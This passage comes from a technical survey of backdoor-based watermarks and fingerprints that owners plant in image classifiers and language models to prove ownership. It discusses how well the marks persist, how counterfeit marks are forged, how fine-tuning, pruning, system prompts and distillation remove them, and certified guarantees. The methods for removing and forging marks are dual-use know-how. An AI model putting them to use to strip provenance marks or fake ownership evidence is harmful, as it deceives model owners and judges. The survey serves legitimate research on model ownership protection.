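Russinovich and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵ for honest claims, assuming that an unmarked model gives each required response with probability 0.001. In *The Shape of Ownership*, a reconstruction of the method scored 0.00 on three unmarked models and between 0.70 and 0.90 on the same models after marking. None of the three unmarked models produced a false positive, which is consistent with the estimate but, on its own, also with a rate as high as 63%.

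Whether a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵ is low enough depends on how many models the owner checks. Screening a million models would produce about 45 false matches, so if ten of the million were real copies, most accusations would be wrong. Repeating the questions raises the false-positive rate when the service draws its replies at random. Russinovich and colleagues found that one fine-tuned copy needed up to 25 rounds to produce two matches reliably. With 25 rounds, the rate under their assumption rises to about 2.4%.

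If two parties claim the same model, Russinovich and colleagues look for the earliest public version that carries a valid fingerprint. Suppose a company publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two companies can both find their fingerprints in the final model, but the first can also find its own in the second company's version. This rule doesn't settle a dispute over a model that leaked before its owner published anything, so an owner should publish a commitment before giving the model to anyone else.

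### Counterfeit marks

An accused party can also fabricate evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, studied watermarks for published datasets in which some pictures carry a secret stamp and a shared wrong label. A company that trained on such a dataset without permission will have a model that reacts to the stamp. Once the owner makes an accusation, the company creates a second stamp that looks different but has the same effect:

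1. It finds the stamped pictures in the dataset by looking for unusual fine detail. This worked with more than 99% accuracy for most of the watermarks in the study.
2. It shows these pictures to its own model to learn the shared label.
3. It trains a small network to generate a new stamp that its own model treats like the original, but that has little effect on a model trained without the stamped pictures.

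The company then presents the counterfeit as its own watermark. Li and colleagues tested six watermarking methods on two image collections and two network designs. The counterfeit watermarks provided statistical evidence of ownership at least as strong as the originals did.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a model responds to both stamps with the same probabilities, no test of its responses can tell which stamp is the original, because any score calculated from them has the same distribution for both. The company can therefore use a counterfeit stamp to dispute who copied whom, although the counterfeit doesn't explain why the company's model reacts to the owner's stamp. They conclude that owners need a dated record or another link to outside evidence. Committing to the stamp before publishing the dataset would be enough, because the company could make its counterfeit only afterwards.

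### Why each test uses up keys

A commitment protects the keys only until the owner uses them. The operator of a service can log every query the judge sends, and when the owner opens the commitment in court, the operator learns which of those queries were keys. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume, as the worst case, that a key becomes public and useless after one test.

An owner with 24,576 pairs could run 24 tests of 1,024 pairs each or more than 1,200 tests of 20. Larger tests catch copies that have lost many of their responses, but leave fewer keys for later disputes. An owner can screen services with small tests and save a large one for court.

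Adi and colleagues also outline a way to prove a match any number of times without revealing the keys. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure for convincing a checker that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The owner proves that a particular model gives the committed labels on the committed pictures. The owner needs the suspect model itself to produce this proof. An owner who can reach the model only through a web interface still has to reveal the pictures to the operator by sending them.

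## Whether the difference survives changes to the model

Owners seldom find their model as they released it. A user may have fine-tuned or compressed it, or trained a new network on its answers. Persistence means that the required outputs on the key samples survive such changes. This requirement conflicts with the requirement that watermarking leave the outputs on all other inputs unchanged.

### Why later training has no reason to keep the mark

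While the owner trains the network on the keys, the loss rises whenever the network gets one wrong. Someone who fine-tunes the network later doesn't have the keys, so their loss depends only on ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning can therefore make the network get a hundred keys wrong without measurably affecting ordinary accuracy, and nothing in the new training corrects those errors.

The same conflict appears in the gradients. The product g(k) · g(x) determines both how much a training step on a key changes the output on a photograph and how much a step on a photograph changes the output on the key. If the owner has separated the mark perfectly from ordinary behaviour, this product is zero for every photograph, and a small step on a photograph neither damages nor repairs the key. In a real network the products are only close to zero, so small changes to the key's output add up over thousands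 of steps. Ordinary training would maintain the keys if most of the products were positive, but then training the keys in would also have changed the network's outputs on those photographs.

An owner can't have both a perfectly confined change and a mark that survives when a thief trains a copy on the model's answers. If the watermarked model meets the ideal formula, a thief who never happens to send a key gets the same copy as they would from the unmarked original. The mark can reach that copy only through answers outside the key set that differ from the original's, even if only in their probabilities. DAWN gives up perfect confinement by altering some of the replies that customers receive.

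### Persistency and unremovability

Adi and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if nobody can remove it without knowing the keys. The definition has to exclude two trivial ways of removing it, because no backdoor could withstand them. A thief can ruin the model so that it answers at random, which removes the backdoor but leaves the network useless. Anyone with enough data and computing time can also train an accurate network from scratch. No watermark could prevent this, and it takes nothing from the owner.

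The definition handles both cases by comparing starting points. Suppose a procedure takes the marked model and, within a time t, returns an accurate model without the backdoor. Persistency requires that the same procedure also return an accurate model within t when started from any other model, so that having the marked model gives the thief no advantage. The backdoor wouldn't be persistent if, for example, five passes over the data removed the mark and kept the accuracy, while five passes from random weights produced a much worse network.

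Unremovability applies the same idea to the whole ownership check. An attacker must not be able to defeat the check while keeping the model accurate. Training a new model from scratch would also defeat it, so the requirement can hold only against attackers who lack the resources to do that. Adi and colleagues derive unremovability from persistency, but they assume that a persistent backdoor exists. Experiments are needed to show whether a given training method produces one.

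### Image classifiers after fine-tuning

In 2018 Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of fine-tuning. Networks that had learned the keys from the start still matched about as many of them afterwards, but networks that had learned them later lost more, especially on CIFAR-100. Namba and Sakuma's relabelled photographs proved less durable in 2019, and in 2021 Lee and colleagues reported that each of the 11 schemes they tested failed against at least two known attacks.

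In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) compared five marking methods on CIFAR-10, from Adi and colleagues' original to more recent ones designed to last. Each network learned 200 keys, which were photographs with text or noise added, photographs altered to fool a classifier, or pictures of house numbers. The researchers trained the networks on 70% of the remaining training photographs and fine-tuned them on the other 30%.

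All five methods lost matches during fine-tuning, and none was consistently better than the others. This was a fairly mild test because the new photographs came from the same collection and showed the same ten classes. Someone fine-tuning a model for a new purpose would normally have less similar data.

Keys that shared one label usually lasted better than keys with several. Ngo and colleagues suggest that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave it fewer examples of each. But sharing one label makes a match less convincing as evidence, because its strength depends on the labels being random and independent.

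A network could stop giving the required answers to the keys and still carry the mark. When the researchers retrained the fine-tuned networks on the original training photographs, without any keys, some of the required answers returned, and in some cases all of them did. The effect was clearest for the house numbers and weakest for photographs with added text, where retraining sometimes reduced the number of required answers further.

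Their explanation is that training had brought the weights to a region of low loss, where the network got both the photographs and the keys right. Gentle fine-tuning moves the weights to where the loss is higher but still within this region, and retraining on the original photographs then brings them back down. A judge could use this as an additional test, but only with access to the suspect's weights or to a service that lets customers fine-tune its model. The match rates also rose and fell during some retraining runs, so the judge would have to decide in advance when to measure them.

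For the same reason, authorised customers might preserve the mark by mixing some of the owner's original photographs into their fine-tuning data. This helped one network design keep several kinds of key, although its match rates still fluctuated. With a second design it made no clear difference, and some marks disappeared faster.

### Language-model pairs after fine-tuning

*The Shape of Ownership*, a recent paper, compares several fingerprints added to Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion weights. It fine-tunes each marked model on four collections of text: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), one of mathematics problems and one of French conversations.

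| Fingerprint | Matches before | After Alpaca | After mathematics | After Dolly | After French | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprint | 8 of 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain & Hash | 7 of 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasery and colleagues' method | 689 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 400 |
| CTCC | 95 of 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 22 |

Fine-tuning completely erased the 1,024 separate pairs but did not weaken CTCC, which responds to a relation between turns of a conversation, possibly because a general relation is harder to erase than a thousand unrelated facts. But the researchers were testing rivals to their own method and rebuilt the fingerprints themselves. Even before fine-tuning, their version of Nasery and colleagues' method matched only 67% of its keys on the smaller model, compared with 99.8% on a model with seven billion weights. They ran the fine-tuning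 tests only on the smaller model. Nasery and colleagues reported that their pairs persisted in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning.

The choice of keys may have contributed to the zero in the Dolly column. The 1,024 key prompts came from Dolly, so fine-tuning on Dolly probably trained the model on the same prompts with their ordinary answers. This can't explain the other three zeros, but it illustrates the risk that the next user's training data will contain natural keys.

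A watermark's survival of one change to the model doesn't predict its survival of another. Heavy pruning eliminated all of CTCC's matches on both of the smaller models in the study, although fine-tuning hadn't reduced them. Chain & Hash, which failed after two of the four fine-tunings, still matched at least half its keys after the same pruning.

A mark can also fail even if nobody changes the weights. On the seven-billion-weight model, four ordinary system prompts, such as an instruction to acknowledge the user's question first, cut the matches for Nasery and colleagues' method from 99.8% to between 5% and 21%. A language model processes the system prompt and the question as one text, so a key that follows new instructions is a different input, and the formula doesn't require a special output for it. An owner who expects the model to run behind other people's instructions has to train it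 on keys placed after many different instructions.

These tests mostly cover what ordinary users do to a model, and a watermark is harder to protect against a determined thief. In a 2025 study, attacks evaded most of the ten language-model schemes tested, with little loss of utility.

### Copying a model through its answers

*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares marks in networks trained on another network's answers. The original CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.05% accurate without a mark. In two tests, the copier sent it 50,000 real photographs, receiving only labels in one test and full lists of probabilities in the other. In the third, the copier used 20 million artificial pictures. The table gives the average share of keys that the copies matched over five runs.

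| Mark | Accuracy of the marked model | Copied from labels | Copied from probabilities | Copied with artificial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped photographs | 89.32% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 84.8% |
| Entangled watermark (EWE) | 89.15% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 87.4% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.01% | 72.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| T2S | 89.54% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 100% |

All four marked models matched every key before copying. Copies made with real photographs lost almost all of the stamped-photograph keys, as the argument about confined changes predicts. Ordinary photographs don't have the stamp, so the marked model's answers to them reveal little about it. Most of the same keys survived when the copier used artificial pictures, perhaps because these pictures include unusual inputs where the mark had changed the network's answers.

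Keys far from ordinary data can survive copying, though they often don't. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, also on CIFAR-10 with labels only, copies of a network marked with EWE matched 69% of the house-number keys and about 65% of those with noise. With another scheme and network design, copies matched 96.5% of the house-number keys.

The two studies used different keys and their own versions of EWE, which could explain much of the gap. The labels could also matter, because all 200 keys in Ngo and colleagues' copying test required the label "airplane", so some matches among the similar-looking house numbers may be accidental.

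### Tying the keys to ordinary behaviour

EWE and T2S try to make the mark inseparable from the skills that a thief wants. EWE trains the network to represent keys and ordinary pictures internally in similar ways, so that removing one should damage the other. T2S instead rehearses the theft. The owner begins with a marked network and an unmarked one that plays the copy, then alternates between two steps:

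1. The practice copy learns to imitate the marked network's probabilities on ordinary training pictures.
2. The owner measures the practice copy's loss on the keys and works out how a slight change in the marked network would have altered the copy. The owner then adjusts the marked network to lower that loss, while a second term preserves its accuracy.

If θ_T stands for the marked network's weights, θ_S for the practice copy's and L for the copy's loss on the keys, the second step uses the chain rule:

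∂L/∂θ_T = (∂L/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_T)

The last factor describes how the copy depends on the network it imitates. The keys never appear in the copy's training data, so the marked network can influence the copy only through its outputs on ordinary pictures. T2S therefore trains the marked network to pass the mark on through those outputs.

This directly departs from "unchanged elsewhere", though it barely changes accuracy. T2S reduced accuracy from 90.05% to 89.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.28% to 70.02% on CIFAR-100. Mei and colleagues don't report how often the models with and without T2S agree, and the CIFAR-10 accuracies alone are compatible with disagreement on anywhere from 0.5% to 20.4% of pictures. They found that giving more weight to accuracy weakened the mark in the copies.

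The mark also weakened when the new network learned from true labels as well as from the marked network's answers, because true labels partly correct whatever the marked network has distorted. In that test, which used a smaller network as the copy, an average of 74% of the keys survived on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, copies trained on labels alone matched 69% of the T2S keys. All 500 keys share one added pattern and one required label, so these matches aren't independent evidence.

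In language models, a leak can be less harmful. *The Shape of Ownership* proposes PROSE, a method that puts the mark into the structure of the last sentence whenever the model answers a question in a chosen field. A mathematics answer might end by relating a calculation, its result and a number in one of four secret patterns. The wording and the number vary, and the answer can still be correct.

The patterns appeared in 98 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems and in none of 500 answers from five other tests. After the four fine-tunings, between 87% and 99% of answers in the chosen field still had them. In the copying test, the copier trained a network on 1,000 of the marked model's replies. When 50 of those replies were to mathematics questions, 57 of 100 answers from the copy contained a pattern. With more mathematics questions, the number settled around 90. With none, the copy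 failed the ownership test. The five other fingerprints in the study didn't survive copying with any mixture of questions.

PROSE achieves this by giving up a small key set. Nearly every mathematics question is now a key, and its required output is any reply that ends in one of the patterns. The formula f_w(x) = f(x) therefore fails across mathematics. This might matter to customers whose software reads the final sentence, though it may not bother those who only need correct answers. The marked model also solved 65 of 100 mathematics problems, compared with 56 for the original, so the training changed more than the phrasing.

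### What a certified guarantee covers

A mark that survives fine-tuning may still fail when someone changes the weights to defeat it. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined SleeperMark, an earlier watermark for diffusion models, which generate images from text. Detection became noticeably worse when random changes to the weights reached a size of 0.009, but changes chosen to impair detection needed to reach only 0.0003. Experiments with typical changes therefore can't bound the worst case. A certified watermark comes with a proof that covers every change up to a stated size.

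The proof relies on adding noise. Suppose the judge adds normally distributed noise to the weights, and the mark appears with probability P. If someone had first shifted the weights by r, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the mark would still appear with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This works because two noise clouds with nearby centres overlap, so no event can be very likely under one and very unlikely under the other. With P = 99%, the mark still appears at least 91% of the time after a shift of 1 and at least 63% after a shift of 2. The certified radius is the largest shift for which the lower bound stays above the threshold for ownership.

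In Cert-LAS, the owner keeps an unmarked diffusion model as a private classifier. The owner trains the released model to generate pictures that look normal to people but that the private classifier assigns to a wrong target class. During training, the owner adds noise to the weights, with more in the layers that fine-tuning tends to change most. To check a suspect model, the judge adds fresh noise many times, generates pictures, and tests whether the private classifier picks the target class significantly more often than for an unmarked reference model.

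The certified radius was 1.48 in normalised units, against 0.81 when every layer received the same amount of noise. The guarantee has narrow conditions:

- It covers only changes to the weights within the radius. A thief who goes further may or may not remove the mark.
- The judge needs a copy of the suspect's weights, because nobody can add noise to them through a web interface.
- It doesn't cover a new network trained on the model's pictures, since that network has its own weights.

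Cert-LAS also did well in experiments, which carry no such guarantee. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four picture collections, the judge still detected the mark at least 99.1% of the time, with the false-positive rate set to one in a million. An older scheme's detection rate fell to zero on all four. These results cover only the fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues tried, while the certificate covers any change within its radius.

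Ngo and colleagues tested five schemes, including a certified one for classifiers, and all five lost matches. This result is consistent with the certified scheme's proof if fine-tuning moved the weights beyond the certified radius.

Cert-LAS has no secret prompt, and ordinary requests for the chosen class produce marked pictures, so it isn't strictly a key-sample watermark. Picture quality changed little by standard measures. For example, FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones, rose from 25.23 to 25.91 (lower is better). But the pictures differ from the original model's, so here too the owner makes the watermark persist by changing ordinary outputs.

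### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Whether a watermark persists also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues treated removal as a game between an owner who knows the secret and a thief who sees only the marked model. Głuch and colleagues later used a game to prove that, under their definitions, every learning task admits at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack.

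Their watermark must meet four conditions. The first three are the error limits from their definition, now tied to computing budgets. Correctness means error is at most ε on ordinary inputs. Uniqueness means someone who trains independently with the owner's budget has error of at most 2ε on the keys. Unremovability means a thief with the marked model and a much smaller budget has error above 2ε on the keys. The fourth condition, undetectability, means this thief also can't reliably tell the keys from ordinary inputs.

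An adversarial defence protects a model's user from hostile inputs. On any set of queries, the model must either make few errors or raise an alarm, and it must not raise alarms on ordinary inputs. A transferable attack is a set of ordinary-looking queries that cause errors in every model trainable within a given budget. Unlike watermark keys, these queries also cause errors in models trained by people who never used the owner's model.

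The proof sets up a game between an owner and a thief. The owner produces a model and a set of keys. The thief receives the model and some queries, which are keys half the time and ordinary inputs otherwise. The thief must answer the queries and guess whether they are a test. If they are keys, the thief succeeds by answering nearly all of them correctly or by recognising the test. If they are ordinary inputs, the thief must answer them well and not mistake them for a test.

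Each side has a finite, though enormous, number of possible programs. A classical theorem by von Neumann then guarantees that both have a best way of choosing among them at random, and that the game has a definite value, which is the thief's expected score under best play. There are two cases:

1. If the value is at least 19/24, the thief's strategy yields a defence. The defender trains a model, runs the thief's strategy alongside it, and raises an alarm if the strategy recognises a test or if its answers differ from the model's on more than 3ε of the queries. Suppose there is no alarm and the strategy's answers have at most 2ε errors. The model's own errors then can't exceed 5ε, which is within the 7ε that the definition allows.
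2. If the value is lower, no thief can reliably answer or recognise the owner's keys. If someone who trains independently can still answer them, the keys form a watermark. If even that person can't, they form a transferable attack.

The best strategy may mix many programs, and the whole mixture must also fit within a computing budget. For programs of size s, a mixture of roughly s · log s of them comes close enough to the best, so the combined program has a size of about s², ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore sets the owner's budget S against a thief limited to less than about √S/log S. This limit is also below the budget the theorem assumes is enough to learn the task, much as Adi and colleagues exclude a thief who can retrain from scratch.

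Głuch and colleagues show by example that all three outcomes occur. They build a task with a transferable attack from fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Half of the task's inputs are encrypted, so an attacker can hide a difficult case among them undetected. For tasks whose possible rules are simple enough to have bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark against sufficiently fast thieves, so a defence doesn't always rule out a watermark.

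The theorem offers little help to the owner of a particular classifier because it covers only tasks with two labels and proves that a suitable strategy exists without providing a practical way to find it. Its probabilities are also weak. The watermark needs to meet the correctness condition only 10 times in 24, and a thief may answer the keys well up to 19 times in 24. Someone who trains independently must be able to do so at least 21 times in 24, so the guaranteed gap between them is only 2 in 24. The proof also considers each input size separately, so it guarantees only that one of the three options exists for at least a third of all sizes.

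Requiring undetectability also rules out many practical keys. Based on experiments, Głuch and colleagues credit Adi and colleagues' scheme with this property, but its keys are abstract pictures, which an operator can easily spot among photographs.
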